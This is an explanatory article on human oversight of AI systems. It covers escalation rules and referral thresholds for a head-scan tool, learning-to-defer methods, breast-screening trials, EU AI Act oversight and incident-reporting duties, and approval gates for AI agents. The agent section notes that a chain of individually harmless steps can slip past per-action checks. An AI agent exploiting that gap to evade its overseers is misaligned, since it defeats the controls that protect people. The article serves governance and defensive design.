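# The components of human-in-the-loop AI governance: escalation, explanation, competency, override, monitoring and distributed accountability

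## What human-in-the-loop governance is and which components recur

Human-in-the-loop governance gives people a defined role in which they review, approve or can change the outputs of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system before or while those outputs take effect. It also includes the rules, staffing and software that this role depends on. A radiologist who confirms or rejects a computer's reading of a scan before it enters the patient's record is in the loop, as is a recruiter who has to approve a shortlist drawn up by a program.

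In everyday usage, the phrase also covers other roles. Someone who watches a running system's results, or a summary of them, and steps in when something looks wrong is usually called a human-on-the-loop. They do not judge each output. A human-in-command decides whether an organisation uses a system at all, and for what. The European Commission's expert group on AI set out all three terms in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The distinction matters because people in these roles can see different errors. A radiologist in the loop can correct the tool's reading of a scan, but reads too few scans to notice that the tool has become slightly less accurate since the hospital bought a new scanner. A supervisor with a year's figures can notice the decline, though too late for the patients already scanned. Neither can usually withdraw the tool, but a medical director can. An overseer is anyone whom an organisation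 assigns to watch an AI system and intervene when needed.

Human-in-the-loop systems take several forms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians working with AI, distinguishes systems that act as an assistant or second reader, systems that sort cases or hand some of them to a person, and systems that draft something, such as a billing code or a clinic note, for a person to check and sign. The review treats drafting systems separately because checking a draft is a different job from reaching a diagnosis with help. Checking can add work that nobody counted, and it can become passive.

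### A hospital with 10,000 head scans

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that reads 10,000 head scans a year for signs of bleeding inside the skull. The figures here are invented. Of the 500 scans that show bleeding, the tool catches 450 and misses 50. It also flags 950 scans that are clear.

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Tool does not flag it | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
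| All scans | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool is right 9,000 times and wrong 1,000 times, so its accuracy is 90%. It also finds 90% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the clear scans (its specificity). Although these three figures match, the tool's flags are wrong far more often than its passes because bleeding is rare. Only 450 of the 1,400 flags are correct, or about one in three, while about one in 172 unflagged scans contains a bleed. Over a year, the tool averages roughly 18 false alarms and one missed bleed a week.

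Accuracy is also a poor measure of the tool's usefulness. A program that declared every scan clear would be useless, yet it would make only 500 errors, half as many as this one. The two kinds of error also do different harm. A false alarm takes up a radiologist's time and may lead to unnecessary treatment, whereas a missed bleed can kill the patient. An overseer who looks only at flagged scans can correct all 950 false alarms but none of the 50 misses.

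### The task, the overseers and the cycle they follow

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for placing people around such a tool. The preprint grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to adequately reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a doctor who happens to notice an odd result does not meet the definition; an organisation has to appoint someone, train them and give them a place in its structure.

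The definition also ties effectiveness to whether harms become less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of achieving this, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when the head-scan tool crashes and a radiologist reads the queue unaided. In error detection, the person has to pick out the 1,000 wrong outputs among 10,000. Synergy also requires the person to leave the 9,000 correct outputs unchanged, so that radiologist and tool together may do better than either alone. Oversight that achieves synergy reduces both the machine's errors and those people introduce.

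The framework has a *task layer* and an *oversight layer*. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation around them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of head scans. The task is to detect an acute bleed, the system highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, radiologists or emergency doctors make the decision, and clinical protocols and hospital software shape how the work is done. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has matching parts. Its task is to reduce risk. Its technology might be software that records diagnoses for audit, and its personnel a senior radiologist and a clinical safety officer. Its organisation includes the time the hospital allots for review, an important part that is easily overlooked.

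Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer itself, arguing for at least three groups of overseers:

- Real-time oversight works on single outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects the AI-written report on one patient belongs here.
- Systemic oversight works on the system's performance over days or weeks. Its overseers can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or change how staff use it.
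- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that the developer retrain the model.

The last two are harder to separate than the list suggests. Either can end in retraining, though one responds to poor performance and the other to an obligation. Their timescales are not entirely distinct either. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time", but their example of it is accumulated patient reports.

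Each group follows the same cycle, which engineers call a control loop. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and either intervene or deliberately leave things alone. An intervention changes the task layer, and the overseers then monitor the result.

In the invented hospital, a radiologist notices that the tool has flagged a clear scan, judges that the error could lead to needless treatment, decides to override it and changes the report. The cycle runs more slowly one layer up. A dashboard shows false alarms climbing, the clinical safety officer weighs how they affect patients, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead then suspends it for the others and reports the problem to the vendor. The layers also pass work to each other. For example, a radiologist cannot retrain the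 model but can report its errors to the people who can. Since the framework describes roles rather than individuals, the same radiologist may be a user of the tool at one moment and its overseer at the next.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection: cues that point to an error must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible within the available time and resources. A failure at any of these points in the cycle is enough to let an error through. For example, if the tool misses a bleed and the scan never comes up for review, a radiologist with full authority to overrule the tool cannot correct the error.

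The evidence for the framework is still limited. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template for documenting oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who decided what exposed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave the matter to the other. The template was useful there, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that fill one in prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that the framework may not extend to systems in which many models or AI agents interact. They think real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and that guardrails may need to be built in before deployment.

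### Six components and where they appear

Laws, health guidance and engineering practice organize human-in-the-loop governance differently, but six components recur. They are easiest to define in the order in which they apply to a case.

*Escalation* passes a case or a problem from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more expertise or authority. For example, a flagged scan goes to the radiologist on duty, who may send it to a neuroradiologist. *Explanation* is information for the overseer or the affected person about how or why the system produced its output, such as a highlighted region on the scan. *Competency* is the knowledge, skill and practice an overseer needs to judge the output. It includes some resistance to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Override* means rejecting, changing or reversing an output, or stopping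 the system.

The remaining components concern the arrangement as a whole. *Monitoring* means continuing to measure how the system and its overseers perform in use. It is done partly to detect drift, a change over time in the system's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that can make its outputs worse. For example, a new scanner that produces slightly different images could cause drift. *Distributed accountability* means dividing duties, and the obligation to answer for harm, among developers, organisations and individuals.

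Five bodies of rules and practice show how far the six components recur. The European Union's AI Act is a general law on AI. In June 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, which is built on six principles. *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023) traces the consultations behind the WHO document to a first meeting in 2017. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on the responsible use of AI with seven elements. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies to any sector and lists its numbered recommendations under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the set of engineering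 practices for releasing, running and updating machine-learning models, and has no single governing text.

The European Commission publishes the AI Act online, with a separate page for each article. Article 4 covers staff knowledge of AI. Article 13 covers the information that users of a high-risk system must be given about it, and Article 14 covers human oversight. Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use such systems. Article 72 deals with monitoring once a system is on the market, Article 73 with serious incidents, and Article 86 with explanations to the people affected.

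| Component | EU AI Act | WHO (2021) | Joint Commission and CHAI (2025) | NIST framework 1.0 | MLOps practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Art. 26(5): user organisation alerts provider and authority; Art. 73: provider reports serious incidents | Accountability principle: points of human supervision, and means to question decisions | Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | MEASURE 3.3, MANAGE 4.3 | Automatic alerts to an engineer on call |
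| Explanation | Art. 13, 14(4)(c), 86 | Transparency and explainability principle | Transparency towards patients | MEASURE 2.9 | Model documentation and version history |
| Competency | Art. 4, 14(4)(a)–(b), 26(2) | Accountability principle: appropriately trained users | Education and training | GOVERN 2.2, MAP 3.4 | No standard counterpart |
| Override | Art. 14(4)(d)–(e) | Autonomy principle: people keep control of medical decisions | No element of its own | MANAGE 2.4 | Return to an earlier model version |
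| Monitoring | Art. 14(4)(a), 26(5), 72 | Responsiveness principle: continuing assessment in use | Ongoing quality monitoring | MEASURE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1 | Automated tracking of inputs, outputs and errors |
| Distributed accountability | Art. 14(3), 26, 73 | Responsibility and accountability principle | Policies and governance structures | GOVERN 2.1, GOVERN 3.2 | Named owners and approval before release |

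The columns agree less than the rows suggest, because the same component can operate at quite different scales. In the AI Act, escalation runs mostly between organisations, from hospital to manufacturer to public authority, and none of the articles in the table specifies which scans a radiologist has to see. Override can mean an engineer returning the whole system to an earlier version of a model or a doctor rejecting a single reading. MLOps offers little on competency because it is a discipline for maintaining software. A hospital could therefore follow any one column in full and still leave a gap that another would have filled.

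They also differ in legal force. Only the AI Act is law. *Article 113 Entry into force and application* makes it binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. WHO's guidance is advice to governments, developers and health services, while the guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI and NIST's framework are voluntary. A hospital can make any of this guidance binding by writing it into a contract.

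The article numbers in the table follow the AI Act as amended in July 2026, except those for Article 26, which follow the original 2024 wording. The NIST column follows version 1.0, published in January 2023. NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in 2024. WHO has supplemented its 2021 document with guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other kinds of data together. Strong and colleagues highlight that guidance's emphasis on managing risk over a system's whole life and involving qualified professionals.

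### Who the AI Act binds, and from when

The AI Act places most of its oversight duties on providers and deployers. Both terms are defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the head-scan case, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist is neither, unless she practises on her own account.

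The duties of providers and deployers depend on what each can control. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, either by building oversight measures into the product or by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out. It must also supply instructions, collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions, monitor operation, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

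A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A hospital that adapted its head-scan tool to look for something else might need to check whether it had become a provider.

Nearly all of this applies only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The provider assesses whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of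 national authorities. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even when final; as the Commission acknowledges, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Neither route depends on whether a person reviews the output, so human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Some Annex III uses are exempt if the system plays only a small part in a decision, as with a narrow procedural task, but a person's approval at the end does not make that part small. If human review were enough for an exemption, the law would defeat itself, because every provider that complied with the oversight requirement in Article 14 would leave the high-risk class.

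EU legislators delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III uses, sixteen months after the earlier date of 2 August 2026. It gives 2 August 2028 for the rules on Annex I products, twelve months after the earlier date of 2 August 2027.

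The amended text, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces it, defers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX and are not deferred. But they cover high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class are deferred, so on a plain reading these articles have nothing to apply to yet. Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2026. The July amendment softened it, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any individual's level. As of October 2026, the articles in the table therefore impose only one component of human oversight in practice, a modest form of competency.

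A head-scan tool would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply to it from 2 August 2028. Even then, product law may take the place of some of them. A paragraph added in July lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Those ranges include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's own duties seem less likely to be limited than the manufacturer's.

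### How often health research proposes each component

Research on working systems, like rules, indicates what people think oversight needs. For health care, Strong and colleagues searched five databases for empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found 17,463 records and kept 140 studies. Among other things, they recorded which measures the studies proposed for making collaboration between clinicians and AI safe and accountable.

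Explainability was the most common component, appearing in 24 of the 140 studies, followed by user training in 14 and ways to contest or override an output in 11. Three other groups had six studies each: frameworks that set out roles, escalation pathways and regulatory requirements; records of when and how AI influenced a decision; and ongoing monitoring for drift. These groups do not match the six components exactly. Escalation shares a group with roles and regulatory requirements, so at most six studies can be counted for it, and distributed accountability is split between that group and the one on records.

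Even the most popular proposal appears in only about one study in six, and the three least popular in about one in 23. Researchers have given most attention to what an overseer sees on the screen and least to what the organisation does around the overseer. This is probably partly because most of the 140 studies (88) concerned diagnostic interpretation, where researchers can give doctors images with known answers and compare their readings with and without AI. That design suits testing explanations but is of little use for finding out whether a warning from a ward reaches a manufacturer. Only 11 of the studies focused on implementation.

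The counts record what researchers recommended, which they had not necessarily shown to work. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluated them. Where there is more evidence, it is mixed. Of the 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led users to rely on the system too much. Some studies reported both. Thirty-five studies described training as a condition of success, compared with 14 that proposed it as a safeguard.

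About 86% of the studies in the review (121 of 140) reported favourable results for people working with AI. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of how well the collaboration works, because "favourable" could mean higher accuracy, time saved or simply that users liked the tool. Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and few measured the effects on patients. Four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning defined success by patient outcomes.

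## Escalation: which cases reach a person, and where they go next

An overseer can correct only the cases that reach them, so the choice of which cases to refer limits what every later component can achieve. Organisations use six kinds of trigger to refer cases: low confidence, unusual input, high stakes, a fixed rule, a random sample and a user's request.

Low confidence and unusual input are statistical triggers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, calls them *ambiguity rejection* and *novelty rejection*. Ambiguity arises when similar inputs have different right answers. On a head scan, for example, a small calcium deposit can look like a small bleed. More training data may not help, because the image may lack the detail that separates the two, or the type of model may be too simple to learn the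 difference. Novelty arises when an input differs from anything in the training data, as when a skull has a metal plate or the scanner is faulty. A system needs both triggers because a model can have high confidence in its answer on a novel input.

Developers can add novelty software as a filter in front of the model without altering the model. But according to Hendrickx and colleagues, it often rejects the wrong cases because it cannot use the model's mistakes. Ambiguity software needs the model's output, and it works only as well as the confidence score it relies on.

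The other triggers do not depend on statistics about the individual case. A hospital might refer every scan from a patient on blood thinners, because a missed bleed is more dangerous for them. It might also have a fixed rule to refer every child's scan, because the manufacturer tested the tool only on adults. An emergency doctor who doubts a result can ask for a human reading. Checking a random sample can reveal errors that the software did not flag and the staff did not suspect.

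### The cost of clearing, flagging or referring a scan

Pattern-recognition researcher C.-K. Chow published the standard rule for low-confidence cases in 1970. In its simplest form, each error carries a penalty of 1 and each referral a penalty of c, which is less than one half. If the model gives its best answer a probability q, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so the model should answer only when q is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers. If c is 0.2, the model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between.

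Errors on head scans do not all cost the same. Suppose that a missed bleed costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a radiologist's review 1, and that the radiologist is always right. Suppose also that the tool can act alone: a scan it clears goes into the record as normal, and a scan it flags sends the patient straight to the stroke team. If the probability of bleeding is p, the expected costs are:

- clear the scan: 100p
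- flag the scan: 5(1 − p)
- refer the scan: 1

Clearing has a lower expected loss than referring when 100p is less than 1, or when the probability is below 1%. Flagging has a lower expected loss than referring when 5(1 − p) is less than 1, or when the probability is above 80%. The tool should refer every case in between. The range is lopsided because a miss counts twenty times as much as a false alarm. If the hospital judged a miss to be three times as bad for patients on blood thinners, their lower threshold would fall to a third of 1%. The same calculation can therefore handle high-stakes cases without a separate rule.

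The invented hospital's 10,000 scans might divide as follows. As before, there are 450 bleeds among the scans that the tool's original cut-off would flag and 50 among the rest.

| Tool's probability of bleeding | Scans | Bleeds | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 7,600 | 10 | Clear | 1,000 |
| 1% to 80% | 2,100 | 205 | Refer | 2,100 |
| Above 80% | 300 | 285 | Flag | 75 |
| All scans | 10,000 | 500 | | 3,175 |

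With its original cut-off and no radiologist, the tool would cost the hospital 9,750 (50 misses and 950 false alarms). Having a radiologist read every scan would cost 10,000. Referral costs about a third as much as either and cuts the missed bleeds from 50 to 10. Finding the last ten would require reviewing 7,600 more scans, which would cost 7,600 and prevent harm that the hospital values at 1,000. Under the rule, those ten bleeds are therefore missed, and anyone who finds that unacceptable is objecting to the value of 100 that the hospital assigned to each missed bleed.

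A random sample does little to help these ten patients. If radiologists read 5% of the cleared scans, or 380 a year, they should expect to find a bleed about every other year. But the sample can be used to check the threshold. If none of the 380 scans shows a bleed, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of bleeding among cleared scans is below 0.8%.

### Fallible reviewers, limited time and bad probabilities

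Radiologists make mistakes, so suppose the reviewer misses 5% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear scans. A referral now costs 1 for the review, plus 5p for the missed bleeds and 0.1(1 − p) for the false alarms. The lower threshold rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. The upper threshold falls from 80% to about 39%, because sending a probable bleed to someone who might dismiss it is now riskier than acting on it at once. A hospital that kept its old thresholds would have a yearly cost of about 4,390 instead of 3,175.

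Radiologists' time also limits referrals. If they can read only 1,000 of the 2,100 referred scans, the hospital should choose those where a review saves most, which are not the scans on which the tool is least certain. At a probability of 50%, the tool's lower-cost option is to flag, at a cost of 2.5, so a review saves 1.5. At 5%, either option costs close to 5, and a review saves nearly 4. The hospital can raise the notional cost of a review until the number of referrals fits the time available. At a cost of 3, the tool would clear scans below 3% and flag those above 40%. Other methods cap referrals directly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases under a fixed ceiling.

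All of these thresholds assume calibrated probabilities, meaning that 1% of the scans that the tool rates at a 1% chance of bleeding show a bleed. Suppose a tool reports 0.8% for each of 1,000 scans, but 1.6% of them show bleeding. It clears them all and misses 16 bleeds at a cost of 1,600, when reviewing the scans would have cost 1,000. The opposite error wastes radiologists' time. If the tool reports 2% when the true rate is 0.5%, they read 1,000 scans to find five bleeds. Drift can make a previously good threshold too high or too low.

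Miscalibration matters only when it pushes a case across a threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, a model with an upper threshold of 80% makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. Small errors matter more at the lower threshold, where the difference between 0.5% and 2% is the difference between 5 and 20 bleeds in a thousand scans. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals once the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A hospital can also treat the tool's probabilities simply as scores and test pairs of thresholds on past scans with known answers to find the pair that best balances errors and referrals. This is reliable only if those scans include enough recent bleeds.

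Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration for particular groups. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that triage systems can delay treatment for some patients while over-escalating others, and they ask for performance figures by subgroup. If a tool understated the risk for older patients and overstated it for younger ones, its overall figures might look right even though older patients' treatment was delayed.

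### Learning to defer

The calculation above assumed the radiologist had the same error rate on every scan. In practice, a reviewer may be excellent on some scans and poor on others. If the reviewer struggles with the same scans as the tool, referring those scans achieves little. *Learning to defer* methods estimate from data where the person is likely to be right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) set out an early version, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) developed it further.

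If all errors are equally harmful and referral has no downside of its own, the best rule is for the model to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the model's best answer is. Chow's rule compares the model's confidence with a fixed number, whereas this rule uses a number that changes from case to case. The model can therefore keep a scan on which its confidence is only 70% if the radiologist is right about such scans 60% of the time. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as what the patient said on arrival.

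One way to apply the rule is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly and the model is too simple to handle both groups. A model trained alone is fitted to all the cases and may do badly on both groups. If it is trained together with its deferral rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group while the larger one goes to the expert.

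Their method adds one more possible answer, "defer", to the model's list. In training, the model pays a penalty for each case:

penalty = −log q(correct answer) − e × log q(defer)

Here q is the share of probability that the model gives to an answer, and e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. The penalty falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answer or, if the expert was right, to deferring. At the minimum, the ratio of the model's score for its best answer to its score for "defer" equals the ratio of its chance of being right to the expert's, so choosing the higher score reproduces the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag call such a penalty consistent. They argue that the one in *Predict Responsibly* is not consistent and does not let the model adapt to the expert. Their proof assumes that the model can represent any function, and their chest X-ray experiments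 used simulated experts.

Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address the complications seen with the head scans: errors with unequal costs, several reviewers and a limit on each reviewer's work. Their system estimates each reviewer's chance of error, then assigns a set of cases together to keep the total cost down. It needs only one reviewer's past decision per case, whereas earlier methods needed every reviewer's. In simulated fraud reviews with nine simulated analysts, it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. Real analysts get tired, learn and leave, and they may review cases differently once they know that a program sends them only the hard ones.

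### Dividing the reading of mammograms and chest X-rays

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme, tested an escalation rule. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the programme. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10; one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field. The trial did not test whether software can clear a mammogram alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

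*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and did 44.2% less screen reading. These figures did not show whether single reading let dangerous cancers through. The test for that is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round.

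Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, studied 105,915 women and reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the upper limit of 1.18 is just within their margin. The trial therefore supports the claim that the AI workflow is not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that the workflow is better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

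Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise came from additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the patient. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers this unlikely for most of them, because they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

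A software update can change which cases an escalation rule covers without anyone editing the rule. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. A rule that assigns two readers at score 10 therefore sends more of the screen-detected cancers to two readers after the update, but still leaves over half of the interval cancers with one reader.

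Screening programmes can also use a score after people have read the images. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a score above a set level then sent a case, even one neither reader had picked out, to the consensus conference, where radiologists settle doubtful cases. This design protects the readers' independence but saves no reading time unless the AI replaces one of them.

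In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examine whether radiologists should see an AI's opinion at all. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. They measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

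The average combines two opposite effects, because radiologists improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated the two opinions as independent although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow misleads both radiologist and software, their agreement adds little evidence, but a radiologist who treats it as independent confirmation becomes too sure. The first mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI's help, so the second is needed to explain the harm.

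Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to assign cases, at $10 for each human reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly everything. If it costs enough, people should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. If readers combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment correctly, many more cases would call for both. They calculated this policy from the experiment's data, one disease at a time, and the study did not test it in a hospital. The result is consistent with MASAI, which compared two complete workflows and cannot separate the effect of the software's marks from that of its triage. Agarwal's result weakens the assumption that adding a person to an AI's output, or AI output to a person's reading, can only help.

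### From the front line to the regulator

Escalation continues after a case reaches its first reader. A second opinion from a neuroradiologist adds expertise for one patient but causes delay. When the same kind of error recurs, say three missed bleeds in a fortnight on one new scanner, the radiologist also has to report a problem with the tool to the clinical safety officer, who takes it to the manufacturer's engineers. The engineers will need the software version, the scanner model, the tool's scores and the correct readings, because they can't reproduce the error from "the AI missed a bleed" alone.

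The AI Act makes parts of this route compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 26(5), in the European Commission's copy of the original text, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend its use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

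Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

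| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting duties pass to the deployer. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's draft guidance, this includes cases where the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

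These deadlines mostly would not apply to a missed bleed. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits notification to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so a patient's death after a wrong reading would fall under medical-device law. A similar limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity rules as an example. Article 26(5) contains no matching exception for hospitals, and its wording does not make clear whether a hospital would have to notify the AI authority of an incident that the manufacturer need not report to that authority.

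Someone also has to recognise the incident. The hypothetical tool misses about one bleed a week even when it works as specified, and a radiologist may regard each miss as ordinary. The legal deadline begins only when somebody connects a patient's deterioration with the reading, so a hospital that has no reliable way of making that connection can meet every deadline while reporting almost no incidents.

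### Approval gates for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, for example to search records, send messages or change files. Reviewing its final output can be too late, because an earlier step may already have caused harm. An *approval gate* makes the agent wait for a person's approval before taking specified kinds of action. The agent proposes an action, and a separate program checks it against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

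The rule from the head scans also applies to agents. If a wrong action would be 100 times as bad as having a person review it, a person should look whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. If the action is easy to undo and a mistake would be only twice as bad as a review, the agent can proceed unless it is more likely wrong than right. Nobody has good estimates of an agent's chance of error on an unfamiliar step, so organisations tend to require approval based on how serious the consequences could be. In kidney care, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes agents that draft notes, sort messages and coordinate referrals within limits set by the institution, and that escalate cases to clinicians. The paper is a roadmap and reports no trial of such limits.

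Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users take responsibility for how they use agents. For accountability, it recommends checkpoints that require human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment. Because people may come to approve too readily, it also recommends checking whether oversight still works.

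An agent can reach a harmful result through steps that are individually harmless, a problem that does not arise with scans because the radiologist sees each one complete. Reading a customer list and sending an email are both routine, but emailing the list may be a data breach. A gate that checks each action separately can approve both steps, so its policy has to take account of what the agent has already done.

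### Alert and approval fatigue

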